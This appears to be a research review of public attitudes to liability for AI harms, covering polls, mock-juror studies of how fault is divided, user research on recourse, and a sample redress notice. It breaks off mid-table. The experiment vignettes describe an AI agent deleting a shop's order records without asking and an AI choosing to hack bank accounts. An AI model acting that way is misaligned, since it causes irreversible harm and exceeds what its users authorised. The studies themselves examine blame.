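Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (April 2026) quoted Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project as saying that his group had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and 90% were opposed, one of the most lopsided survey results. Wisor was criticising a state bill that he thought would reduce AI companies' liability.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
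|---|---|---|
| Secure AI project, Illinois | Whether AI companies should be exempt from liability | 90% opposed |
| Institute for Family Studies, US | Whether families should be able to sue over harm to a child | 90% agreed |
| AI Policy Institute, US | Whether AI companies should be liable for harms from their technology | 73% agreed |
| DOAR, US | Whether companies bear responsibility when a chatbot plays a role in a suicide | About 67% agreed |
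| YouGov, Britain | Whether companies should be legally liable for damage caused by their AI | 64% in favour |
| Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Canada | Who is primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people | 56% chose AI companies |

An exemption from liability sounds like a special favour, which few people want to give a large company. Opposing an exemption doesn't show which liability rule a person prefers, because supporters of negligence and of strict liability could both oppose it while disagreeing about whether a careful company should pay.

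The Institute for Family Studies asked about some of the worst things that could happen to a child, and its question required only that the AI had "contributed" to them. A question about an adult who lost $200 through bad tax advice would probably get a different answer. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, but had no neutral option. People also tend to agree with statements in polls, particularly if they have not thought about the subject before. These features probably raised the figure, but there probably would have been a majority without them. In the DRCF survey, only 7% or 8% chose "I don't know" when asked who should prevent harm.

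Making people choose one party has the opposite effect. Suppose everyone surveyed thinks the developer and the deployer are equally responsible. If a pollster asks about each company separately, both will score 100%. If the pollster asks who is most responsible, each might score 50%. Some of the Canadians who chose parents may therefore also have blamed the AI company. The list of options matters too. YouGov's question about the break-ins treated the company that built the AI and the company that deployed it as one, so the answers can't help divide a loss between the two.

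The polls also rarely mention the possible drawbacks of liability. The Institute for Family Studies did ask whether Congress should give priority to protecting children or to stopping state laws that could burden tech companies and slow the industry's growth, and 90% chose protecting children. But in that question, the burden falls on the industry. If a provider responded to liability by raising prices or withdrawing a free service, its users would bear some of the burden, and support for liability might be lower.

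These polls differ in country, date and sample as well as wording, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 64% and 90% comes from the wording. To measure that, a pollster would have to give two versions of a question to random halves of the same sample. But majorities supported liability even when the question was fairly neutral and did not mention children, as in YouGov's British poll.

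## Experiments on how people divide blame

Respondents to the DRCF survey could hold the developer, the host and the user all fully responsible for preventing harm. When a court apportions fault, the shares must add up to 100%, so raising one party's share lowers another's. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to divide fault this way as mock jurors in invented lawsuits over AI accidents.

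### Four invented lawsuits

Participants first learned a simplified test for negligence, covering carelessness, causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four cases, each involving a $100,000 loss. They divided the fault among the victim, the AI, the person who had used it and the company behind it.

| Case | What happened | Verdicts that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
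| Leaked manuscript | An author emails an unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to a chatbot to get feedback. The company trains its AI on the upload, other users extract long passages and post them online, and the publisher cancels the book deal. | 40% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website on a server shared with a neighbour's shop. The AI deletes the shop's order records without asking. | 37% |
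| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings. A scammer plays one to her husband, who sends a ransom. | 16% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man gives a friend an AI's diet plan and suggests fasting as well. The friend ignores the AI's warning about kidney conditions and ends up in hospital. | 10% |

Participants gave the AI some of the fault in 97 of the 389 usable verdicts, or about a quarter, and 36% of participants did so in at least one case. They blamed the AI most often in the two cases where it had clearly contributed to the harm. Its contribution was less clear in the kidnapping case, where nobody could tell whether the scammer had used the AI recording or one made with older software, and in the diet case, where a doctor testified that the AI's plan was safe.

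Some participants treated the AI almost as an independent worker. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the shop's records "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 20% of the fault for revealing the manuscript but thought the company should have taught it not to do that.

### Where the AI's share goes

In the second phase, participants learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so they had to divide the 100% again between the victim, the company and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed it. Blame leakage resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the blame can also fall on the victim.

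In their first verdicts on the leaked manuscript, three participants all assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Their second verdicts all differed. The table shows what each would mean in a state where defendants pay only their own share.

| What the participant did | Author | Company | Editor | Company pays | Author recovers at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
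| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Moved blame to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The participant in the last row took the AI's 15 points and 10 of the company's, then gave 15 to the author and 10 to the editor. The company would pay $25,000 less than if it absorbed the AI's share. The author would lose $15,000 even if the editor could pay in full, and would collect only $30,000 instead of $55,000 if the editor had no money.

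Whether the middle verdict counts as leakage depends on what should happen to the AI's share. One view is that a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for having to pay other defendants' shares as well. By this standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%) that had blamed the AI. It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

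The other view treats the AI like a bankrupt defendant. American courts usually spread a bankrupt party's share over everyone else in proportion to their fault, which is what the middle verdict did. By this standard, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. (The other two had put all the fault on the AI, so there were no shares to raise in proportion.)

The 27% figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame onto victims and users, since someone who raises every share in proportion may just be rescaling the numbers. The 73% figure matters more to anyone who thinks a company should be accountable for whatever its AI does. Both figures exclude the verdicts that never blamed the AI. Across all 389 verdicts, leakage occurred in about 18% by the stricter standard and 7% by the more lenient one.

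Some of the verdicts in the 73% may have been sensible. The kidnapping and diet cases produced 25 of the 97, and their facts gave little reason to blame the company. But even if blame leaked in all 25, it must also have leaked in at least 46 of the other 72, or 64%.

A more serious weakness is that no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Participants could see their earlier answers, so they did not forget them, but some would probably have changed their minds anyway. The participant who took 10 extra points from the company did more than reassign the AI's share.

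### Rules with a sudden threshold

In the third phase, participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into payments, and a calculator showed the result as they typed. A third of them learned rules under which payments change gradually. The others learned one rule with a threshold, such as the bar on victims who are at least 50% at fault. Under that rule, a victim who is 49% to blame for a $100,000 loss can collect $51,000, while one who is 50% to blame gets nothing.

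Jurors who sympathise with a victim could be tempted to adjust the facts to avoid such a rule. One participant who had put 50% of the fault on the victim in the data-loss case lowered it to 49%, with almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it might have to pay the user's share too. This increased the company's maximum liability from $10,000 to $95,000. The participant assumed that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the case description had not mentioned.

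Such changes were rare. Of the 258 verdicts under a threshold rule, 10 crossed the threshold (3.9%), nine of them in the victim's favour. In the group that learned only gradual rules, 3 of 131 verdicts (2.3%) crossed the same thresholds. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect by itself. Nguyen and colleagues combined the four and estimate that a threshold rule made a verdict on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6 points. None of the participants who explained why their verdict crossed a threshold mentioned the rule, though one wrote that the company should be "fined at a higher rate".

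The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since the data for the 51% rule are compatible with an increase of almost 15 points. Too few verdicts fell near some thresholds to test those rules well, particularly the rule that a victim with any fault gets nothing. Real juries may also behave differently. In an earlier study of actual verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss, the legal scholars Eli Best and John Donohue found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where that would bar compensation. But the study compared different states, so something other than the rule might explain the difference.

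Threshold rules have another problem even if jurors apply them honestly. Participants were fairly consistent about who deserved more blame. A party that had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so usually received at least as much blame as one that did not meet both conditions. Participants were much less consistent about the exact numbers. When a participant judged two parties alike on these points, their shares of blame were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% if the shares had been shuffled at random. A rule that treats 49% and 50% differently is therefore based on the least reliable part of the verdict.

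### Making the company pay the user's share

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that a victim could collect the full award from either. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic waste, and the EU's product liability directive also uses joint and several liability.

Under the proposal, with the leaked verdict of 25%, 30% and 45%, the author could collect $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money, instead of $30,000. That is still $15,000 less than the $90,000 due if the company had absorbed the AI's share, because the proposal doesn't address blame that leaks to the victim. In almost a quarter of the verdicts that blamed the AI, the AI's share leaked only to the victim.

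The main objection is that a company only 1% at fault might have to pay almost the whole award. This could ruin a small firm and might discourage it from offering a useful service. Nguyen and colleagues accept that deployment could slow but think better safeguards would be worth it. Their experiment could not test that judgment. Their results offer some reassurance that jurors would not invent 1% of fault just to make a rich company pay, since few participants crossed that threshold. But participants did not know whether the user could pay, and the temptation would be greatest when the user could not.

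A more direct remedy would be to instruct jurors that the company is responsible for what its AI did, as an employer is for an employee. This would protect both victims and users from leakage, though the experiment did not test it. One participant suggested the same principle unprompted: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI does not specify where jurors should put any blame they still feel the AI deserves.

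### How much the AI decides for itself

People blame an AI much more when it chooses how to do something. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 British and American participants read one of three versions of a story about an AI that hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

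| Version | User's average blame | AI's average blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |

When the AI chose the illegal method, whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference to how participants divided blame. This matters for AI agents because their providers' terms make users responsible for everything the agents do. Participants would probably accept that rule for someone who ordered a theft, but less readily for someone who asked for a €40 kettle and got a €400 coffee machine. However, a mistaken purchase is much less serious than hacking, so the difference in blame may not be the same size for purchases.

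Carro and Lagnado also added the developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and attributed less of the harm to the user, but no less to the AI. A user may therefore fare better when the developer is also in court. When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants saw the human as the greater cause, even for the same action.

Users can be blamed for harm even when they have little control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people in China and South Korea held passengers in driverless cars more responsible for an accident than passengers in ordinary taxis. They expected passengers in driverless cars to foresee what might happen, even though they did not think these passengers had more control over the car. A company could similarly argue that people who rely on a chatbot despite its warnings should have foreseen what might happen.

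Users disagree about who is responsible for a chatbot's manipulative behaviour. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 22 participants held the company responsible when a chatbot presented itself as an authority, while 8 named the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot's reasoning was opaque, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. One participant thought that a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area", a doubt that could help the company defend a fault-based claim if jurors shared it.

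### Who should pay, and whether explanations matter

Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, asked 572 people how much the users and developers of machines should pay in damages in 37 situations. Participants saw both as legally responsible but expected developers to pay more. The amounts varied widely, depending partly on how morally wrong the event seemed and whether it had a victim.

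People might expect developers to pay more because they think developers can better afford it, not because they blame them more. But Valerie Hans, an American legal scholar, studied real jurors and found no support for the simple idea that juries make companies pay because they are rich. The jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, though they were also suspicious of injured people.

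A common proposal is to make AI systems explain their decisions, so that people can tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested how such explanations affect blame in three experiments with 1,153 participants. In the first, a company's AI rejected a job applicant. Some participants read no explanation, others read that the applicant lacked experience, and the rest read that the AI had rejected her for being a woman. In the other two, a hospital's AI gave a patient low priority in the emergency room, and the patient either received medication after a long wait or died.

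An explanation alone did not change how much participants blamed the AI, its developer or the organisation using it. A discriminatory explanation increased blame on the developer most, on the organisation less, and on the AI little or not at all. A patient's death mainly increased blame on the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls: the developer for how the system reaches a decision, and the hospital for where it uses the system.

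Explanations may still help a victim prove a case. Taylor would have a much stronger legal claim with a written admission of sex discrimination than without one, whatever the public thought. But few real systems would admit to discrimination so openly. A company could also choose explanations that sound reasonable but hide the real problem. The experiments suggest that it would then attract no extra blame.

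These experiments also offer some evidence against the fear that an AI will become a scapegoat for its maker. Participants who cited the AI's own role to justify their answers blamed it much more, but they also blamed the developer slightly more. This seems to conflict with blame leakage, but the two studies measured blame differently. Lima and colleagues used a separate seven-point scale for each party, so a participant could blame everyone heavily. The mock jurors had to divide 100% among the parties, so they could blame one more only by blaming another less. Blaming the AI may therefore do little to protect the developer's reputation but still reduce what the developer has to pay in court.

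### Human-like language about AI

Critics argue that phrases such as "the AI decided" make a machine sound responsible for what a company built. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes people's views. The final sample was 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Half of the texts described the AI in human terms, for instance by referring to how models "think", and the other half covered the same facts in more mechanical language.

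Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. In one example, a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours and a customer arrived to find the restaurant closed. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, they found evidence that the human-like wording had little or no immediate effect on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, they found similar evidence for the developer or deployer, but the results for the user and the AI were inconclusive, so the wording may still affect how people rank those two.

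Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. After a single reading session, they were much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Yet there was moderate evidence that the articles left their rankings of how responsible users and developers or deployers are largely unchanged. People's ideas about who is responsible may be more stable than their general attitude to AI.

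The ranking was a fairly crude measure, however. A participant who cut the developer's share of the blame from 60% to 45% might still rank it first, but the change would be worth $15,000 in a $100,000 case. Participants also read the texts only once, and years of hearing about machines that "decide" things could have a larger effect. The mock-juror study provides some independent support for the result, because participants who thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel were hardly more likely to assign fault to the AI. An AI's actions in a particular case seem to affect blame more than the words people use to describe the AI.

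### Real juries and injured users

All of the participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike many real jurors. The training was also demanding enough that 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Those who remained may have been unusually patient and comfortable with percentages, so a typical jury might divide fault less consistently.

Participants also decided alone, whereas jurors have to discuss a case. If a quarter of jurors would blame an AI, a jury of 12 would include three of them on average, and about 97% of juries would include at least one. The other jurors might persuade them that the company should answer for the AI because it built it. Or the jury might compromise by putting more fault on the victim. Nobody can tell from individual answers which is more likely.

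The written cases also state as fact points that would take up much of a real trial. Participants in the data-loss case read that the company could easily have made its AI ask for permission before deleting files, which a real claimant would have to prove. The company's lawyers would argue that the feature was impractical or that the user had ignored a warning, and the claimant's lawyers would try to keep the jury's attention on the company. Participants read only a few paragraphs of agreed facts, so their answers can't show how well either side would succeed.

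In all four cases, the user and the victim were different people. Many people harmed by a chatbot were using it themselves, like the subscriber with the missed insurance deadline. Jurors might combine the blame they would give a careless user and a careless victim, or they might sympathise with someone who trusted a product and lost money. The same company also developed and deployed the AI in each case, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between an airline and the developer of its chatbot.

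People who have been injured may react differently from the participants in these experiments. Lima and colleagues note that people in economic games punish others more when they have lost out themselves than when they are only watching. Victims of a chatbot's error might therefore blame the company more than an observer would, but others might blame themselves and never complain. The study of driverless cars found much the same pattern whether participants imagined being involved or being an outsider, but imagining an accident is very different from having one.

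## What users say they want to be told

Unlike the mock jurors, who judged harm that had already happened, someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deadline has to decide beforehand how far to rely on the answer, usually without knowing what the company would do if the answer were wrong. Few researchers have asked users directly what they want to know about liability. In broader surveys, users put accuracy and privacy first. Questions about accountability come up mainly in discussions, where people can raise points that the researchers didn't list.

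### Accuracy and privacy come first

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people in 27 countries between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders, who develop AI or products that contain it, and 56 policymakers, who work on AI regulation or advise on it.

Participants chose which two of six things matter most to them when they use an AI tool. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded guide for companies that draws on the same survey, reports that 73% chose being able to trust that the output is accurate and 49% chose privacy. Because each participant chose two, the other four options averaged just under 20% each. One of the four concerned responsibility, and it was not in the top two for end-users, builders or policymakers. Another was knowing that an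 output comes from AI, which is what most disclosure laws require companies to tell people. About a third of policymakers chose it, compared with 13% to 15% of end-users and builders.

Participants then rated the importance of 13 kinds of information from 1 to 5 and said whether an AI tool they had used provided each one. Smith and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, so that a 4 became 75. They measured availability as the percentage of participants who answered "yes", excluding those who did not know. The gap is importance minus availability.

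| Group | Average importance | Average availability | Average gap | Said current practice meets their needs very well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 81.9 | 46.9 | 35.6 | 28% |
| Policymakers | 83.2 | 60.2 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Builders | 83.7 | 65.1 | 19.4 | 53% |

The averages here come from the note to a chart in the paper. The main text gives slightly smaller gaps of 35, 22 and 17 points. Some gaps differ slightly from importance minus availability, probably because not everyone answered every question. A gap is only a rough measure, because it subtracts a percentage of people from a rating.

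All three groups rated the information as about equally important, so they differ mainly in what they think is available. For example, 80% of builders said their AI tool provided clear privacy information, compared with 66% of end-users. Many companies publish this information, but builders may know better where to find it. Only 29% of end-users, compared with 73% of builders, knew of system cards, in which developers describe an AI product's safeguards and limits. A company that used only a system card to explain who is responsible for errors would therefore reach few of its customers.

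The percentages do not represent AI users in general. Smith and colleagues recruited participants through an online research platform and their own professional contacts. About two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, and a similar share were under 35.

### How recourse compares

One of the 13 kinds of information was about recourse, meaning a way to challenge an answer or report harm. Every group considered recourse important, since each gave every item an average of at least 3.97 out of 5, or about 74 out of 100. End-users' smallest gap was 20 points, for information on what a tool should and should not be used for, so their gap for recourse must have been at least that large. Their gap was 25 points for privacy and 55 for confidence indicators, which show users how sure the AI is of an answer.

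Smith and colleagues left out people who didn't know whether their chatbot had a complaints procedure, which makes recourse look more available than it is in practice. Those people can't complain any more easily than people whose chatbot has no procedure. If 60 people say their chatbot has one, 40 say it doesn't and 30 don't know, availability is 60% by this method, but only 46% of the 130 people know of a procedure they could use.

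End-users also imagined asking a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours. The chatbot listed some common causes, and these participants chose the three additions to its answer that they would find most useful. Builders instead imagined choosing an AI model for a customer service chatbot.

| Information | End-users with a headache | Builders choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 74% | 43% |
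| Explanation of how the AI reached its answer | 66% | 55% |
| Limits on what to use the AI for | 44% | 38% |
| Confidence | 39% | 48% |
| Privacy | 11% | 19% |
| Recourse | 8% | 16% |
| Independent audits | 4% | 13% |

Only about 20 of the 250 end-users put recourse in their top three, so there was little demand for it when reading an answer. But hardly more chose privacy, which the same people had ranked among their top two concerns overall. The exercise shows what helps people judge a particular answer rather than what they care about most. The headache answer had not harmed anyone, and the recourse option was just a link for reporting an error or requesting a review, with no mention of compensation.

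Builders were twice as likely to choose recourse, perhaps because they were choosing a supplier they would depend on for months. Their version of the option also included a promise of help if the model made "serious errors". People may want to know about recourse more when they sign up for a service than when they read a single answer. However, the 16% is only about 15 builders, and a builder's needs differ from a consumer's.

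In early 2026, Smith and colleagues also held a focus group with 20 end-users, who discussed cases where AI had misled someone. In one, a woman with chest pain asked a chatbot what to do, and it suggested she had stress or indigestion. She was having a heart attack and reached hospital just in time. Even when the stakes were high, participants talked mostly about sources, explanations and confidence, and some added that the system should make clear what not to use it for. So the absence of harm in the headache question is probably not the only reason few people chose recourse. But the researchers had asked which information would best help participants reach their goals, and the woman's goal was to find out whether she needed a doctor. A relative considering a claim afterwards might have chosen differently.

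Accountability came up when the group discussed privacy. One participant wanted to know where companies kept users' data and what they used it for, then asked, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" Several others thought current rules were too weak to hold AI companies to account. They were asking for what Bovens called a forum, a body to which companies must explain and justify their conduct. An injured user also needs to know who will pay, and having a strict regulator may not settle that.

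### What people ask in discussions

Participants raised accountability more directly when they discussed an AI tool for pregnancy and childbirth. For *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) held four online focus groups with 24 people living within 100 miles of a large Michigan hospital. Eleven were pregnant or had given birth in the previous three years, eight were health workers such as doulas, and five were clinicians. The researchers showed them a mock-up of a tool that answers questions using documents checked by clinicians. If the tool has no suitable document, it declines to answer and offers to forward the question to the patient's clinician.

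In all these groups, people commonly asked who had checked the information, when, and "what happens if it is wrong?" They wanted a clear chain of command, a way to report errors and confirmation afterwards. One clinician asked who would manage the tool and keep it up to date. For these participants, accountability included maintaining the tool as well as answering for failures.

One participant thought the tool might give correct advice that contradicts a doctor who is "still old school". A patient who reports such a conflict needs to know who will decide whether the tool or the doctor is right. If the hospital that runs the tool also employs the doctor, the patient may doubt that the hospital will decide impartially.

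Reporting an error also carries risks for the user. One participant feared that the tool might flag a question as problematic or illegal, and that a doctor would then use it against the person who asked. Some worried about being reported to child protection services. To complain about a wrong answer, a user may have to reveal the question that led to it, so a complaints form should explain who will read the complaint. Otherwise, people with sensitive problems may be less likely to complain.

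Balloli and colleagues suggest that services publish a "service card" covering the tool's limits, its sources, its privacy rules and how to seek recourse. They also propose that services send a confirmation to users who flag an error and tell them about any correction. But the participants were discussing a hypothetical tool that had not harmed anyone, and the study reports no requests for compensation. The study is therefore good evidence that people think about what happens after an error, but not of what they would demand after losing money or being injured.

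Liability came up in a study of labels for AI tools in health care, even though the researchers had not included it. In *Building Trust*, Sielaff and colleagues (2026) brought together 159 Michigan residents in 2024 for online sessions of five and a half hours. Participants learned about AI in medicine, discussed it in small groups, and then each divided 21 votes among ten kinds of information a label might contain.

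| Information for the label | Votes |
|---|---|
| How the tool protects my privacy | 500 |
| Whether it works for all patients, whatever their gender, race, ethnicity, age or disability | 439 |
| Whether it meets industry standards for safety and effectiveness | 432 |
| How my carers use it | 422 |
| Whether it improves health | 410 |

If everyone had used all their votes, an even split would have given each option about 334. Privacy was therefore clearly ahead, but participants spread their votes fairly widely, and many said that all ten items mattered. When they could suggest additions to the label, some mentioned liability, the tool's funding, its effect on patients' costs and possible conflicts of interest. Liability wasn't one of the original options, so it is unclear how many votes it would have received.

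Many participants also assumed that someone would thoroughly test an AI tool before a hospital used it, so they gave safety less weight than they might have. Sielaff and colleagues warn that this assumption is not always correct. Patients may make a similar assumption about liability, since they can easily imagine complaining to the hospital or suing it. A person who uses a chatbot at home has no hospital to turn to, and the DRCF survey suggests that few people take compensation for granted in that case.

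### What people do with the information

A complaints address is not very useful if nobody knows what happens after a complaint. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about the information they would act on. The doctors looked at a mock-up of an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers looked at a mock-up of one that places students in courses. Each participant imagined using the system and described what they would do.

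The researchers identified 12 categories of information and 60 kinds of action. Three of the categories concern accountability: how to get help or give feedback, what the consequences could be for the user, and how the system might affect the user's dealings with others, such as patients or parents. Interviewees who wanted to report a problem also wanted to know what would happen next and how soon.

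One teacher would "lose faith" in a system that took a semester to correct an error, because the students would already be in the wrong class. A doctor wanted a reply within about 20 minutes to a medical question, and within perhaps an hour, or at least the same day, to a financial one. OpenAI's terms allow 60 days for settling a dispute. Some of this gap is reasonable, because a doctor needs help before treating a patient, while a claim for compensation usually comes after the harm and takes longer to investigate. A notice should therefore give separate response times for urgent help and for claims.

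Another teacher read that a system was 95% accurate and asked what happens to "the other 5%" and how many of them would know how to correct the error. Cooper and colleagues made the same point with their skin cancer example. An accuracy figure can help users decide whether to rely on a system, but not what to do if they receive a wrong answer.

Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mental actions that interviewees described, such as setting expectations or deciding whether to use the system, and 470 visible ones, such as contacting support or consulting a colleague. Information about complaints may therefore help people who never make one, because it affects whether they use the service.

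The interviewees, however, were professionals who answer to their own patients and students for the decisions they make with AI. Someone planning a holiday with a chatbot has less reason to study how the service handles errors. The mock-ups also included realistic features, such as a way to request an audit, which may have prompted some of the answers.

### Six questions about accountability

None of these studies was designed to list what users want to know about liability and redress. The list below combines what participants asked with what an injured person would need to know, based on the court cases, contracts and complaints procedures described earlier.

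| Question | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for errors? | Direct | Participants in the childbirth study asked who was accountable, and some in the health-label study wanted liability on the label |
| What is covered? | Partly inferred | Many end-users wanted to know what to use an AI for; the need to know which losses a company will pay for is inferred |
| How can I complain, and when will I get a reply? | Direct | Balloli and colleagues heard requests for a way to report errors, and Mansi and colleagues for response times |
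| What evidence should I keep? | Inferred | A screenshot made Moffatt's claim against Air Canada much easier to prove |
| What remedy is possible? | Partly inferred | Participants in the childbirth study wanted errors dealt with openly; the need for information about compensation is inferred |
| Will the company tell me about a failure? | Partly inferred | Participants in the childbirth study wanted confirmation after reporting an error; alerts for other people who received the same wrong answer are inferred |

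The parts without direct support mostly concern money and proof. Users may care less about these, but the studies also gave them little reason to mention them, because the questions were mostly about what would make an AI tool trustworthy or useful. People also rarely think about evidence until someone disputes their story. Some users in the DRCF survey had needed redress but didn't know how to get it, and they might have welcomed this information even if they had never thought to ask for it.

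Advice to companies has a similar omission. Smith and Luka recommend reporting tools inside the product, contact details, response times, human review and a way to appeal, but they don't mention compensation in any of their six steps on accountability. They illustrate the need for recourse with the Apple Card, a credit card launched in 2019. Some customers suspected that women got lower credit limits than men, but they struggled to get an explanation and could complain only to ordinary customer service. New York's financial regulator investigated and eventually found no unlawful discrimination. A clear explanation at the start might have prevented much of the dispute.

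### A sample notice

Suppose Tallybird Ltd, an invented British company, sells consumers a chatbot that answers questions about personal income tax. The chatbot runs on a model built by Corvane, another invented company. An adequate notice might read as follows.

| Question | Tallybird's answer |
|---|---|
| Who answers for errors? | Tallybird Ltd, whose address and phone number are below. Corvane built the underlying model, but you do not need to contact Corvane. |
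| What is covered? | Penalties and interest that HMRC charges you because you followed a wrong answer about UK personal income tax. We pay up to £1,000 a year, and you do not have to prove that we were careless. We do not pay tax that you owed anyway, or losses caused by incorrect figures you gave us. For larger or other losses, you may still have a legal claim. This promise does not reduce your legal rights. |
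| How can I complain? | Tap "Report a loss" under the answer, or phone us. A member of staff will reply within one working day and decide your claim within 14 days. If you have a tax deadline in the next two days, phone us and we will help you the same day. |
| What evidence should I keep? | The conversation, which you can download, and any letters from HMRC. If you have saved your conversations with us, we can send you our copy. Only our complaints staff will read your claim, and we will not use it to train AI. |
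| What remedy is possible? | A corrected answer, an explanation of what went wrong and payment for any loss we cover. If you disagree with our decision, you can go to an independent dispute scheme free of charge or take us to court. |
| Will Tallybird tell me about a failure? | Yes, if you have saved your conversations. If we discover a fault that may have affected an answer you received, we will email you within five working days. |

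Each row gives information that a victim would otherwise have to spend time finding. The first means the user does not have to work out whether Tallybird or Corvane made the mistake. The second separates the company's own promise from the user's legal rights, so that a person with a £3,000 loss does not assume £1,000 is the most they can recover.

Tallybird can only publish such a notice if it is prepared to keep its promises. If 1 in 1,000 users received a penalty each year because of a wrong answer, the penalties averaged £300, and all those users claimed successfully, Tallybird would pay 30p per user a year, plus the cost of handling the claims. A company running a medical chatbot could face much larger losses and might not be able to afford a similar promise. It could still answer all six questions honestly, even if its answer to the second were that it pays only what the law requires.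 A company with terms like those described earlier would have to tell users plainly how little it offers.

The notice is too long to put under every answer. Some participants in the health-label study worried that long labels would discourage reading. Sielaff and colleagues point to medicine labels, which put the most important warnings in a prominent box and leave the details to a leaflet. Tallybird could show its name and the "Report a loss" button under each answer and put the full notice behind a link. Given the responses to the headache question, sources should take up more space than information about recourse. A confidence score could help too, but only if Tallybird had checked that answers marked 90% certain were correct about 90% of the time.

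The promise to warn users about failures is the hardest to reconcile with their wish for privacy. To send a warning, Tallybird needs some record of users' conversations that shows who received which answer. Its notice lets users choose whether to save their conversations, but those who don't will miss the warnings. Many people would probably accept a record of their tax questions in exchange for warnings. But someone who had asked a pregnancy chatbot a question they feared a doctor might use against them could reasonably prefer to leave no record, even if they would never learn that the answer was wrong.

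## Whether telling users about responsibility and redress changes their trust

A user who reads Tallybird's notice learns who will pay for a wrong tax answer, but not how often the chatbot gives one. The promise might make that user trust the chatbot more, even if its answers are often wrong.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Scharowski, 2024) uses a common definition of trust as a person's attitude towards something they expect to help them reach a goal, when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on a chatbot's advice. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still rely on it because they can't afford an accountant. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do, although some have defined trust as how often people follow a machine's predictions, which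 is reliance.

Trust is warranted if it matches how trustworthy the system is. Scharowski therefore argues that raising trust is not always desirable, and that people should keep some distrust of an AI that doesn't deserve their trust.

Information about redress can increase trust in the company, in its chatbot's answers, or in both. Users may be right to expect Tallybird to compensate them for its errors but wrong to assume that it makes few. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 tax questions right, and its users act on 60 of the answers, including six wrong ones. After the company promises compensation, they act on 80, including eight wrong ones. If a right answer saves a user £20 and a wrong one costs £300, the 18 extra right answers save £360 and the two extra wrong ones cost £600. Even if the company reimburses the users, the users and the company together are £240 worse off. If a wrong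 answer cost only £100, they would be £160 better off.

A guarantee costs an unreliable company more than a reliable one, so users can also reasonably infer that a company offering a guarantee expects few errors. Economists call this a signal. If each harmful answer costs £300 and every victim claims, a company that harms 1 user in 1,000 pays 30p per user, while one that harms 1 in 50 pays £6. The signal is weaker if few victims claim. If only one in five does, the less reliable company pays £1.20 per user. A complaints address costs about the same to publish whether or not the chatbot is accurate, so it is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

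### The DRCF's driver analysis

Respondents to the DRCF survey rated how confident they were that generative AI is being developed and rolled out responsibly, and how confident they were in eight more specific statements. Thinks Insight & Strategy then estimated how important each of the eight was in explaining the first rating.

| Statement | Relative importance |
|---|---|
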